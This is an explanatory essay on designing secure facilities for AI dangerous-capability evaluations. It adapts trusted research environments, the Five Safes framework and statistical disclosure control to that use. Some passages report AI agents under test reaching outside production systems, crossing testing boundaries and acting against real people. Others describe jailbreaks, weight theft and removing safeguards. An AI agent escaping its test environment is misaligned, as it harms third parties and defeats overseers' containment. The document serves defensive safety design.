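# Secure facilities for AI evaluations that produce hazardous outputs

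## Why the results of a safety test can be dangerous

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would cause serious harm if someone misused it. AI developers, government institutes and third-party evaluators run these tests before a model is released, and the results help determine whether it is released and with what protections. The tests usually cover breaking into computer systems and making biological or chemical weapons, and some check whether an image generator will produce pictures that are illegal to own. In many of these tests, the model can succeed only by producing something dangerous. For example, if a model succeeds in a test of whether it can write a working attack program, the tester then has a copy of that program.

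A hazardous output is anything a model produces in a test that could itself cause harm, or break the law, if someone kept, saw, copied or ran it. Many tests produce no hazardous outputs. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the aim of testing as finding out whether a system is approaching, or has passed, a level of ability that makes severe harm possible, and says that testers often cannot measure this directly. For example, nobody can ethically check whether an amateur with a chatbot can build a bioweapon. Testers instead use a proxy test, a harmless task chosen because success on it indicates the dangerous ability. One such test is a multiple-choice exam on how a pathogen is made, which produces only a list of answer letters.

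An exam score is weak evidence, though. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in an explainer on safety evaluations that a model's ability to supply information does not show how easily a malicious person could have found it elsewhere. Uplift studies address this by giving the same task to people with and without the model and comparing how far each group gets. In a position paper, Michiel Bakker and his co-authors (2026) argue that this difference, the extra ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already give, should be a core measure of safety. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for CSIS, a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno argues similarly that an impressive skill becomes dangerous when it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm. To find out whether it does, testers have to use tasks that more closely resemble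 the harmful one, and these tests leave them holding more dangerous material.

### Why testers reduce safeguards

A released model comes with safeguards: training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, filters that block suspicious questions and answers, and monitoring of how people use it. These lower a model's score on a dangerous task without removing the underlying ability. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) defines a model's effective dangerous capability as its compliance (how often it answers) multiplied by its accuracy (how often the answer is right). A model that would get 80 per cent of the questions right but answers only one in twenty scores 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, which could be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. On biology questions, most of the models in the experiment scored below 0.05 in their original form. When the experimenters removed the safeguards, compliance rose sharply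 and accuracy held steady, and the larger the model, the higher the resulting score.

An ability that the public version of a model will not use still matters, because determined people get at it anyway. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes how they do so. Attackers write jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model out of refusing. Customers of some developers can use a fine-tuning service to retrain a model until it stops refusing. Hackers or insiders can steal the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, including those of a version that never refused anything. A test of the safeguarded model therefore sets only a lower bound on the harm an adversary could do, since nobody can try jailbreaks that have yet to appear. Bowen and colleagues still want the model tested both with and without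 safeguards, because one with dangerous abilities and firm refusals may be fit for release behind a monitored interface but not as a download.

Developers and regulators have also moved toward testing models with fewer safeguards. OpenAI (2026) tested its models' hacking ability without the filters that protect its public products, to estimate the most the models could do. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports several biology scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version, which had no safeguards, because refusals had lowered the ordinary version's scores. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, calls for developers to give evaluation teams adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, and for testers to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a plausible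 misuser would.

Removing a model's safeguards can leave some refusals in place and affect its behavior on harmless tasks. Anthropic's helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dangerous biology tasks. In the *Safety Gap Toolkit* experiments, retraining a model to comply typically lowered the quality of its answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while directly disabling refusal barely changed it. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examines the more troubling possibility that training a model to go along with harmful requests makes it behave badly even when the question is benign. A facility may therefore house a model whose behavior its developers have studied less than that of the public version.

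The testing facility may also house the model far from its developer. Early in 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that outside evaluators mostly saw safeguarded versions of models. By September 2026, Anthropic was having external evaluators test versions of its models with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

### What a run leaves behind

The smallest result of a test is its score, a number that is usually safe to publish. The test also produces a transcript, the full record of the run, which includes the model's messages, reasoning and tool use. There may be artefacts, which are files the model made during the run, such as a program, a document or an image. If specialists judged the work, the results also include their ratings and comments.

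In Anthropic's biology and chemistry tests, the scenarios being scored can be more dangerous than the scores. Experts in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence worked with the model to develop catastrophic scenarios, then rated each one from 0 to 4 for uplift and from 0 to 3 for feasibility. The biologists' median uplift score was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and the panel judged the scenarios largely feasible. Anthropic published these figures, which inform readers without helping an attacker. But the rubric defines the top feasibility mark as a pathway that a "motivated expert could execute without significant modifications". By that standard, a scenario rated 3 is a workable plan that someone has to store or destroy.

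Failed runs also need careful handling. A transcript in which the model gets nine steps right and the tenth wrong scores zero on a strict test, but a skilled reader might correct the last step in an afternoon. Expert comments can add to the danger, because a reviewer who explains why a plan would fail also reveals what to fix.

### Three hazards, four questions

Exploit code (a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software), a protocol for making a pathogen and an illegal image are all hazardous outputs, but a facility needs to handle each one differently. Four questions distinguish these types of output.

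| | Exploit code | Pathogen protocol | Illegal image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is possession itself unlawful? | Usually not; intent and use matter | Usually not, though terrorism or weapons law may apply | Yes, in any quantity |
| Can the harm be undone? | In part: owners can repair and rebuild systems | No: nobody can recall or patch it | No: copies persist |
| Does the danger fade with time? | Yes, as owners patch the flaw | Hardly | No |
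| Can the output act by itself? | Yes, if it runs on a connected machine | No: it needs materials, skill and a laboratory | No, but its existence is already the offence |

Exploit code is the only item here that can do damage with no further human effort. It is also the only one with a remedy, since the tester can report the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI did so after its models used a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the vendor, during a test in July 2026. But a patch protects machines only once their owners install it, and a transcript may also reveal a method of finding flaws that stays useful long after the original flaw is fixed.

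A written protocol causes harm only if someone follows it, but it is uncertain how much reassurance this offers. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which AI made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage work. However, that trial used models from mid-2025, and their successors are much more capable. A protocol can also remain useful to an attacker for a long time, because a vaccine against even one pathogen can take years to develop and may fail, whereas a software vendor can sometimes fix a vulnerability within days.

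Some images are illegal to make or keep, and sexual imagery of children is the main case. In Britain, as in many other countries, making or keeping a single such image is a crime, and a tester's good intentions may be no defence. Securing the facility does not remove this risk, because the tester may have broken the law before anything could leave it.

The EU's Code covers two of these distinctions. Its list of features that contribute to systemic risk includes harm that can arrive faster than anyone can respond and harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse. These features describe the risk of a model on the market. A facility stores specific files, so its operators also have to consider possession and shelf life.

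### How harm leaves a facility

A safety test can cause harm outside the facility if an authorised person takes or publishes too much, an outsider steals material, or the agent under test acts beyond the facility. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser.

An authorised researcher who puts a vivid transcript in an appendix to prove a point exposes the hazardous output as fully as a deliberate leak would. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also considers deliberate misuse. Evaluators with deep access learn how to get past a model's safeguards and where its filters are weak, which would help an adversary if it leaked. A malicious evaluator could also ask a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues regard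 such misuse as extreme and think that technical, legal and physical controls can probably contain the security risks. That judgement seems fair for a handful of vetted specialists, but it becomes harder to rely on as more organisations receive unsafeguarded models.

An evaluation facility holds two things a thief would want, the unsafeguarded model and the archive of test results. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Testers sort their runs by whether they succeeded, so a thief who copies the archive gets the dangerous material with the working items already marked.

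AI agents can also cause harm during a test without anyone releasing a document. In 2026, OpenAI's models reached another company's production systems during a cyber test, and OpenAI disclosed that activity had also crossed the intended boundaries at two outside testing partners. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations that year after agents acted against real people. Inspecting every file before release would not have caught any of these incidents, because nobody had asked to release a file. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which covers tests with reduced or disabled safeguards, warns against relying on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards alone. It tells operators to limit an agent's permissions and to rehearse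 shutting it down.

### The nearest precedent, and where it fails

Statisticians have worked for decades on how to let outside researchers analyse confidential records, such as tax returns or hospital histories, without releasing them. They use trusted research environments (TREs), also called data enclaves, which are secure facilities where approved researchers work with the records and staff check each table or graph before it leaves. Many facilities judge access by the Five Safes, a framework that covers people, projects, settings, data and outputs. TREs are a natural precedent for secure AI evaluation facilities because both hold material that is too harmful to release, produce findings that are useful to the public, and need to let outsiders in to work. TREs have also existed long enough to have had failures, so their history provides evidence about which rules work in practice when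 researchers are busy.

Dangerous-capability evaluations differ from the precedent of trusted research environments (TREs) in one respect. A TRE handles sensitive inputs and is supposed to release only safe outputs, whereas these evaluations can produce dangerous outputs from harmless inputs. For example, a model given a plainly worded instruction and a copy of some everyday software can produce an exploit.

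The custodian of a trusted research environment (TRE) knows before a project starts which records are confidential, and can choose the room, software and people to match. An evaluator learns how dangerous the material is only after the run is over, and so has to prepare for the worst the run could plausibly produce. The results are also harder to check. A table of hospital statistics can reveal only facts that were already in the records, and a checker can go back to those records and count how many patients each figure is based on. A new protocol has no such source to check against, so an expert must judge whether it would work, which means that one more person sees it.

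The contrast is not absolute, because an unsafeguarded model and some test questions are also sensitive inputs. Much of the thinking about secure evaluation has focused on protecting these inputs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for infrastructure that protects developers' intellectual property, ideally with "double-blindness", under which the evaluator cannot directly access the model's parameters and the developer cannot learn exactly which tests the evaluator ran. A TRE would be a good template for such a system. But double-blindness does not secure dangerous results, such as an exploit stored in the evaluator's results folder.

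## How a trusted research environment works

Suppose an economist wants to know whether a government training scheme raised its participants' wages. She needs individual pay records, which are confidential. In Britain she might apply to the Secure Research Service, the TRE of the Office for National Statistics (ONS). The records there are de-identified, meaning staff have removed names and other direct identifiers. The TRE's other controls exist because someone who studied a detailed record might still work out whose it was.

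### One project from application to closure

The economist must first become an accredited researcher. ONS requires a degree with a substantial share of mathematics or statistics, or at least three years of quantitative research experience. She takes a free course on data security and the safe release of statistics, passes a test, and accepts a declaration committing her to protect confidentiality. Her accreditation lasts five years, and her name normally goes on a public register. A colleague without the qualifications can work under provisional accreditation only if a fully accredited researcher at the same organisation supervises the work and takes responsibility for any breach.

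As well as being accredited, she has to get this particular project approved before she can use any data. Her application sets out the project's aims, its methods and the datasets it needs. ONS staff check that the project is feasible, an ethics centre assesses it, the data owners decide whether to allow it, and the UK Statistics Authority accredits it. In the year to September 2026, applications to ONS took a median of 50 working days to be approved, or 33 excluding the time they spent back with the researchers. Making the data available took a median of 17 more.

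ONS staff then create her account and a project space that contains only the datasets she asked for. ONS's *Service updates* list four access levels for datasets, from those that researchers may open only in a designated safe room to those they may use from home over their employer's approved network. The strictest level among a project's datasets applies to the whole project, so adding one highly sensitive file can mean doing all the work in a safe room.

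The workspace usually looks like an ordinary computer desktop with statistical software, but the records stay on the facility's servers. British TRE operators and researchers wrote a specification called the Standard Architecture for Trusted Research Environments (SATRE). It requires operators to stop users copying data out through the clipboard, block outbound internet connections by default, and keep each project's users and data separate from those of other projects. Users must prove their identity in at least two ways when they log in, and they may not share accounts, so that the logs show who did what.

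The economist has to request the release of her table of results and cannot simply email it to herself. ONS officers check every request, including whether the output fits the approved project's aims, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance*. They also look for figures that could reveal something about an identifiable person or firm. Once a checker approves the table, a TRE built to SATRE's design records what was released, when, and who authorised it.

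Some files cannot leave the environment at all. The economist may use machine learning to produce tables, charts, reports or code, but ONS does not let her export or import a trained model. SATRE's guidance notes that binary files and very large numeric files are hard to check by hand, and treats never releasing them as a valid policy.

At the end, she exports the code others would need to reproduce her work, and ONS closes the project. If a journal's reviewers ask for more analysis, staff can reopen the workspace as she left it. A record of the project stays on the public register.

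### The Five Safes

*The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) traces the thinking behind these controls to the start of 2003, when the ONS board considered a plan for a virtual centre where academics could analyse sensitive records. The plan included a framework covering projects, people, settings and outputs. Its designers added data as a fifth part a few years later, so that the framework could also describe files with less identifying detail. Statistical agencies in several countries have since adopted it, and it has shaped legislation in Britain and Australia. *Five Safes*, by Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, poses each part as a question, and the economist's project was subject to a control for each.

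| | Question in a TRE | Control that carries it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | Project application, ethics review, the data owner's consent |
| Safe people | Will the researchers use it properly? | Accreditation, training, a declaration, loss of access for breaches |
| Safe settings | Does the facility limit unauthorised use? | Locked-down workspace, individual logins, activity logs |
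| Safe data | Could the data reveal who someone is? | Removal of identifiers, no more detail than the project needs |
| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal it? | A check on everything before it leaves |

The framework treats "safe" as a matter of degree and does not set a required level of safety. Desai and colleagues want the people in charge to consider each question separately at first. An ethics committee should be able to decide whether the wage study is a proper use of tax records without knowing which computer system the economist will use, because the ethics don't depend on it. Afterwards, someone has to look at all five answers together and decide whether the whole arrangement is acceptable.

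That second step allows a strong control to make up for a weak one. Green and Ritchie give the example of a single dataset released in three forms. If an agency puts the data on the open internet, it cannot control who uses them or why, so full anonymisation has to provide all the protection. If users download the data under licence, the agency knows something about them and can leave in more detail. In a secure facility, with vetted projects, compulsory training, an isolated workspace and a check on every output, staff need to remove only the direct identifiers. The economist can therefore work with detailed pay records because the other four controls on her are strict. Desai and colleagues compare this balancing to adjusting a graphic equaliser, the row of sliders on a stereo.

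*The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) distinguishes between the flow of data from the agency to a few researchers and the flow of results from those researchers to the public. A TRE can give researchers detailed data because it tightly controls the results that reach the public.

### Does a strong control really offset a weak one?

Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020), in *Not fit for Purpose*, reject the equaliser and argue that a house of cards is a better comparison, because a wrong judgement about people can bring down all the other controls. They ask which of those controls could compensate if nobody had properly vetted a researcher. A remote workspace does not stop a determined user from recording the screen, and she can leave even a guarded room with whatever she has memorised. Stricter project approval helps little, because the applicant writes the project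 description.

They also object that the framework assesses risk at a single moment, although people's motives change and new outside data can make an old release identifiable. It also gives no priority to strong technical methods such as differential privacy, which adds a calculated amount of random noise to statistics to limit what they reveal about any one person. An organisation can follow the Five Safes and declare its data safe without measuring anything.

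Green and Ritchie reply that Culnane and colleagues misrepresent the framework by reading "safe" as an absolute standard. They add that numerical measures of risk are less objective than they look, because the analyst has to guess how much an attacker already knows and how hard the attacker will try. They concede that organisations can turn the framework into a box-ticking exercise, and mention a British government body that calls itself "Five Safes compliant", a phrase they regard as meaningless. The criticism that assessments are static seems to apply less to actual TREs than to the framework on paper. At ONS, accreditation expires, and changes to a project go through the same review as a new application.

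None of this fully answers the house-of-cards objection, but the two sides disagree about it less than they seem to. Green and Ritchie themselves write that the controls depend on one another, since a user's mistakes depend partly on the computer system and the system's protections depend partly on the user's training. It seems that one control can offset another only when it blocks the same route. For example, an output check will catch a disclosive table whether the economist was careless or badly trained, but it won't catch a photograph of her screen.

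TREs can tolerate that gap because hardly any of their users are trying to identify people. Desai and colleagues report that the great majority of errors by academic users are honest mistakes, and that most of the rest come from researchers who ignore a rule because it is inconvenient. They knew of no statistical agency that had ever prosecuted a researcher for misuse, and they think researchers take the loss of data access or funding more seriously than the threat of a criminal case. They favour training that encourages researchers to share the data owner's aims. Much of this rests on the experience of people who run such facilities, but it explains why TREs devote so much effort to their users.

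### Sending code to the data

The ONS model lets researchers see individual records and relies on them not to look up people they know. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English patients' health records, doesn't let researchers see individual records, so they can't look anyone up. The Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* describes the platform, which in 2023 covered the primary care records of more than 58 million people.

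A researcher on OpenSAFELY writes code that specifies the study, choosing from variables that the platform's staff have prepared. She tests the code on dummy data, which is structured like patient records but doesn't describe real people. The platform then runs the code on the real records, on the servers of the companies that already hold them for family doctors. She gets back only aggregated results, such as counts and averages, and two trained checkers independently review these before any are released.

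OpenSAFELY has four levels of access. Only developers at the record companies can see the raw records. A small number of OpenSAFELY engineers can access a version with the identifiers replaced by codes, and a similarly small group can see the extracts for each study to check their quality. Researchers work at the fourth level, with aggregated results. The platform also publishes a log of all code run against patient data, and the code itself within a year.

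This removes the temptation to browse, and it makes the audit much stronger, because the public can see what analyses each researcher ran on the data. It is less convenient for the researcher, who has to find her errors without looking at real patients' records, and the Bennett Institute expects applicants to have strong programming skills. Results can still leak information, so the output check remains necessary. Green and Ritchie mention earlier work that found this risk in systems where researchers submit code remotely, and that proposed restricting the outputs. Ritchie answered that controls on the researchers might do more good, which is another example of the equaliser.

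### What the standards require

The first version of *SATRE* had 160 statements, 75 of which were mandatory for compliance. Version 2.0 adds rules for federation, in which several TREs work together, as DARE UK explains in *SATRE 2.0 is here*.

Several mandatory items govern what leaves the environment. The operator must have a written process for checking outputs, apply it to all of them, and make particular people responsible for the checks. Only the data's owners or their delegates may export anything. The operator must also encrypt stored data, have procedures for responding quickly to incidents, and publish a policy on when it deletes data.

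SATRE recommends, but does not require, that operators hire people to try to break in, rehearse their response to an incident, and log who opened which dataset. A TRE could therefore comply without ever having its defences tested. Threat modelling (systematically listing who might attack and how) and physical protection are optional. The specification also calls for operators to prevent unauthorised exports only "to a reasonable extent", and notes that a user could photograph the screen. That standard may be proportionate when the users are trained economists.

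HDR UK's *Trusted Research Environments* (2020), draft guidance from the national institute for health data, sets out numbered requirements under each of the Five Safes. It puts more weight on the researcher's history and interests, requiring applicants to disclose their affiliations, funding, conflicts of interest and record of using data safely. Providers must log all access and should be able to bar users who break the rules, with a right of appeal. Outputs leave through an "airlock", a holding area where staff or software review them. HDR UK advises facilities to assume that anything they release may become public, even if the researcher does not plan to publish it.

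The UK Statistics Authority is considering tighter rules for organisations that host data. Its *Consultation Regarding Proposed Changes to Research Accreditation Criteria*, which closed in October 2026, proposes requiring them to accept audits, disclose past security incidents and report suspected breaches without undue delay. They would also have to confine access to people physically in the UK and take steps to detect users who disguise their location. A researcher could lose accreditation for negligently letting an unaccredited person see identifiable data.

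### The five questions for a hazardous evaluation

The Five Safes can organise the design of an evaluation facility too, but each question needs new wording.

| | Question for a hazardous evaluation |
|---|---|
| Safe projects | What decision depends on this test, and could a less dangerous test settle it? |
| Safe people | Who may operate the model, and who may read what it produces? |
| Safe settings | What could the agent reach if it used every ability it has? |
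| Safe data | Which version of the model, and which test materials, does the test need? |
| Safe outputs | What may leave, what must stay inside, and what should staff destroy? |

The project question has to come first, since the only sure way to avoid storing a hazardous output is not to make it. A TRE's panel weighs a study's public benefit against the risk to people already in the records, while an evaluation panel would weigh the value of an answer against creating a hazard that did not exist before.

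For "data", the sensitive input is the model. A TRE gives researchers no more detail than they need, and an evaluation facility could likewise limit the model's abilities to those a test requires. A team that tests hacking, for example, may not need a version that also answers questions about pathogens. The "people" question applies separately to running a test and reading its results, because these are different jobs. Following OpenSAFELY's levels, a few people could handle the raw transcripts while most of the team, and any outside evaluator, worked from scores. The "outputs" question also covers files that stay in the facility. A dangerous file remains dangerous there, whereas the economist's unreleased tables add little to the risk from the records already held.

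Much of the TRE model would also suit a facility for hazardous AI evaluations. Accreditation would let the facility rely on another body's check of someone's background and training, though the training would have to cover the relevant hazards instead of statistics. Project approval would require evaluators to justify a test before running it. A single controlled exit for outputs, with a named person responsible for each release, would help prevent an overconfident researcher from publishing hazardous details. An audit trail would show who had opened which files.

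The controls a TRE places on people do not work on the AI agent under test. A TRE trains its users, makes them promise to follow its rules, publishes their names and can end their access. These measures work on people who have a career and a reputation to protect, and an agent has neither. The closest equivalent to the user training is the agent's safety training, which evaluators often want removed for the test. Operators can shut an agent down, but they cannot rely on the threat of shutdown to make it follow the rules.

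Green and Ritchie describe a debate among users of the Five Safes over whether to class AI systems under people, settings or outputs. They cite a 2022 review which concluded that the existing framework could handle AI models, with ethical problems under projects, staff training under people and technical limits on disclosure under outputs. That works for a model that researchers build from confidential records and want to take away. An agent under test is harder to place, because it uses the workspace as a researcher would, is itself the sensitive material, and also makes the outputs. Bailie and Gong's two flows do not cover an agent that reaches an outside system, because it is neither receiving data from the custodian nor publishing a result.

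OpenSAFELY resembles an evaluation of an AI agent in that a machine does the work and the human sees only the results. But a reviewer can read a researcher's code before it runs, and the code then runs as written. An agent chooses its steps during the run, so approving its task does not mean approving its actions.

Culnane and colleagues' objection is strongest when the user is an agent. With no control on the "people" side, the setting alone has to contain a user that may be very good at getting around it, and a reasonable effort is no longer enough. Even ordinary conveniences have to be reassessed. For example, SATRE lets operators put a copy of a public software library inside the TRE, so that researchers can install tools such as statistics packages without going onto the internet. An agent in a hacking test might attack the server that hosts that copy.

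## How results are checked before they leave

When the economist asks ONS to release her table of wages, an output checker must decide whether any figure could reveal something about an identifiable person or firm. Checkers use statistical disclosure control, the rules and methods that stop published statistics from revealing such facts. *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) separates identity disclosure, where a reader works out whose record a figure describes, from attribute disclosure, where the reader learns a fact about someone. The fact can be approximate. *Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020), a report for the EU's statistical office, gives the example of a reader who can infer that the richest person in a named village earned between €740,000 and €780,000. Whether that counts as a disclosure depends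 on how much uncertainty the data's owner considers enough protection. An office could remove all risk only by publishing nothing, so every rule gives up some useful detail to reduce the risk.

### Small cells and dominant firms

The simplest rule sets a minimum cell count. A frequency table counts the people or firms in each category, and the office withholds any cell with fewer than n. If a cell contains one person, anyone who recognises her learns whatever else the table gives about that category. If it contains two, each can subtract their own figure and learn the other's. If it contains three, two of them would have to pool their figures to learn the third's.

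*10 is the safest number that there's ever been* (Ritchie, 2022) argues that three is the only threshold with an objective basis, but ten is the most widely used. An ONS research laboratory adopted ten in 2003, partly because of simulations that have since gone missing and partly because researchers would accept it, and other facilities copied it. Secure facilities in Britain's public sector now use thresholds from three to thirty. OpenSAFELY, the platform for English health records, withholds any statistic that describes five or fewer patients.

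Large cells can also reveal information about individuals. If a study reports that every student in its survey had tried cannabis, anyone who knows that a particular student took part learns that he has tried it, however large the survey. Statisticians call this class disclosure. The course slides in Safe Researcher Training's *Statistical disclosure control*, which British researchers study before they get access, treat cells of 0 or 100 per cent as a problem at any size. The exception is a cell that could only be empty, such as the number of 16-year-olds with a degree.

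Magnitude tables, which add up amounts of money such as the turnover of every mining company in a region, need a further check because one company can account for nearly all of a cell's total, even when dozens contribute. Let X be the cell's total, N the number of contributors, and x₁, x₂, x₃, … their contributions, largest first. Suppose X is 100, company A contributes 60, company B contributes 35, and ten small companies together contribute the remaining 5.

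| Rule | The cell is unsafe when | Result for this cell |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum count | N < n | Passes at n = 10, with 12 contributors |
| (n, k) dominance | x₁ + … + xₙ > (k/100) × X | Passes at (1, 90), since 60 < 90; fails at (2, 90), since 95 > 90 |
| p% | X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁ | Fails at p = 10, since 5 < 6 |

B's managers know their own turnover is 35, so they can subtract it from the published total of 100 and learn that A's turnover is at most 65. The true figure is 60, so their estimate is 5 too high, or 8.3 per cent. The p% rule requires the closest such estimate to be at least p per cent too high. At p = 10, the estimate would have to be at least 6 too high, so the cell fails.

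A dominance rule based only on the largest contributor misses this because it ignores what B's managers know. *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the sdcTools handbook, calls that rule inadequate for this reason. A dominance rule based on the two largest contributors catches the cell but tends to withhold too much. Suppose A had contributed 50 and B 42. B's managers would then estimate A's turnover at 58, which is 16 per cent too high, but the office would still have to withhold the cell because the two companies together would exceed 90 per cent of the total. The p% rule, which the chapter prefers, would allow the office to publish the cell.

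The chapter also says that offices must keep the value of p secret. If B's managers knew that the cell with 50 and 42 had passed at p = 10, they could divide their upper limit for A's turnover by 1.1, lowering it from 58 to 52.7.

Many checkers never run the p% test, which requires the individual contributions behind each cell, and a finished table doesn't show these. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024), a guide for data services, reports that when a service leaves some rules out, it typically drops the dominance rule. Dropping it seems reasonable for a count of hospital patients, each of whom counts once, but is riskier for business records.

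### How two safe tables expose one person

A checker who withholds one unsafe figure often has to withhold a safe one too. In an example from sdcTools, an industry produces €56,600 million across three subsectors. If the statistics office withholds one subsector's figure and publishes the other two, 47,600 and 8,002, any reader can subtract them from the total to get 998. To prevent this, the office has to withhold one of the other two figures as well, which statisticians call secondary suppression.

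Subtracting one table from another, known as differencing, can also reveal information about one person, and is harder to spot. Ritchie gives a table with 12 rural residents aged 50 to 54, and another, restricted to homeowners, with 11. Both counts pass a threshold of ten, but together they show that exactly one rural resident of that age does not own a home. Suppose the tables also gave average incomes of £30,000 for the 12 residents and £29,000 for the 11 homeowners. A reader could then calculate that the remaining person's income is £41,000 (12 × 30,000 − 11 × 29,000). Percentages can also reveal information about one person. If a table shows that 92 per cent of 12 residents are white, a reader can work out that one of them is not.

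Offices usually defend against differencing by raising the threshold, which works poorly. Ritchie calculates that stopping counts of one or two from emerging from this pair of tables would take a threshold of 35, which would leave only some of the totals. A higher threshold can even increase the risk. Suppose a table divides 40 residents into 36 without a degree and 4 with one. At a threshold of three, the office publishes both figures. At five, it hides the 4 and reduces the published total to 36, but a reader who finds the total of 40 in another table can subtract to find the 4. It is debatable whether a count of four was worth hiding, but by the office's own standard, the stricter rule has exposed a figure it was meant to protect.

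No checker can rule out differencing, because someone might combine any table with another that has already been published or will be published later. The work also grows quickly as checkers consider larger combinations. With an archive of 1,000 earlier outputs, comparing a new table against each one takes 1,000 checks, against every pair about 500,000, and against every set of three about 166 million. Facilities therefore compare new tables only against a manageable set, such as the same researcher's recent outputs.

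### Rebuilding the records from the tables

Differencing typically exposes one person at a time, but in 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that someone with enough approximate counts could recover most of a database. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the argument using a database of n people, each with a secret yes or no, such as whether they have a disease. The attacker already knows everything else about them, and asks how many people with various combinations of characteristics have the disease. The owner answers every question with an error of up to 5 per cent of n. The attacker then looks for any list of n secrets that fits all the answers.

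Any list that fits the owner's answers must be at least 80 per cent correct. Suppose the list wrongly marks a group of sick people as healthy. Because the attacker asked every possible question, the owner must have answered how many people in exactly that group were sick. The true count is the size of the group, while the list gives zero. The owner's answer was within 5 per cent of n of both, so the group can contain at most 10 per cent of n. The same reasoning limits the people wrongly marked as sick to another 10 per cent.

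This attack takes 2ⁿ questions, far too many for any database of realistic size. Dinur and Nissim also found a practical version. Its number of questions grows only in proportion to n, but it needs more accurate answers, with errors well below the square root of n (100 for a database of 10,000 people). Cohen and colleagues quote a textbook's summary of the general lesson: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

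The US Census Bureau tried such an attack on its own tables. It had published more than 150 billion statistics about the 308.7 million people in the 2010 census, and many of these statistics described census blocks, which can have a single resident. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) took 34 of the 180 sets of tables and used optimisation software to find individual records that would add up to them. In the smallest blocks, anyone can do this without software. The full record of the only resident of one block in Yankton, South Dakota, can be assembled from three tables: one shows a single white resident, another that the resident is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he isn't Hispanic.

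In 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fits the tables (with age in bands). An earlier version of the attack, which used two fewer tables, had determined the records of 83 million people. The team then linked the rebuilt records to lists of names and addresses to see what an attacker could learn. They focused mainly on people who were the only one of their sex and age band in the block and whose race or ethnicity differed from most neighbours', since an attacker could guess the majority's without census data. The exactly rebuilt blocks contained 3.4 million such people, and the attack inferred their race and ethnicity with 95 per cent accuracy.

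Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, disputes an earlier claim that the Bureau's researchers could re-identify 179 million people. Muralidhar argues that the researchers relied on just one of a practically infinite number of record sets that fit the tables, each of which would attach different identities to the records. Abowd and colleagues reply that any two sets that fit the tables must be identical in 70 per cent of census blocks and can differ in at most 20.1 per cent of records nationwide.

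That seems to answer the objection for the 97 million people in those blocks, but the blocks are smaller than average and hold less than a third of the population. The attack also recovers the file from which the Bureau made its tables, and the Bureau had already swapped some households between areas in that file to protect them. So even a perfect reconstruction doesn't always show who really lived in a block. An attacker would also need good outside data, and when the team tested commercial lists from around 2010, only 37 per cent of the usable entries matched a census record on person, block, sex and age band. The study does establish that adding people up into tables did not hide their records, although the Bureau's 2010 rules had assumed it would.

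### Differential privacy and its cost

For the 2020 census the Bureau adopted differential privacy, the noise-adding method that Culnane and colleagues fault the Five Safes for not prioritising. Formally, a method M of producing results is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

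In differential privacy, the smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less anyone can tell from the results whether a particular person was in the data. Unlike the protection a threshold gives, this guarantee holds no matter what else an attacker knows.

This protection makes results less accurate. To protect a single count, a standard method adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε, so at ε = 1 the count is typically wrong by about one. Each further release uses up some of the protection. If a total ε of 1 is split evenly across a hundred overlapping counts, each has an ε of 0.01 and is wrong by about 100 on average. That error hardly matters in a count of a million, but it makes a count of 12 useless.

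Abowd and colleagues report that the 2020 system defeated their attack and kept the figures accurate enough for redrawing voting districts. They found that the alternatives, such as withholding more cells or swapping more households, either failed to protect people or damaged the data too much. Many of these researchers worked for the Bureau, so they were assessing their own agency's choice.

A research project in a TRE releases far fewer figures than a census, and checkers there still mostly rely on thresholds. The census result matters to them mainly because it concerns the volume of figures released. A checker who approves each table separately has no measure of how much the approved tables reveal together.

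### Rules or principles

When a result breaks a rule but seems harmless, a rules-based checker refuses it. A principles-based checker treats the rule as a default and lets the researcher ask for an exception if the result discloses nothing, it matters to her work, and such requests are rare.

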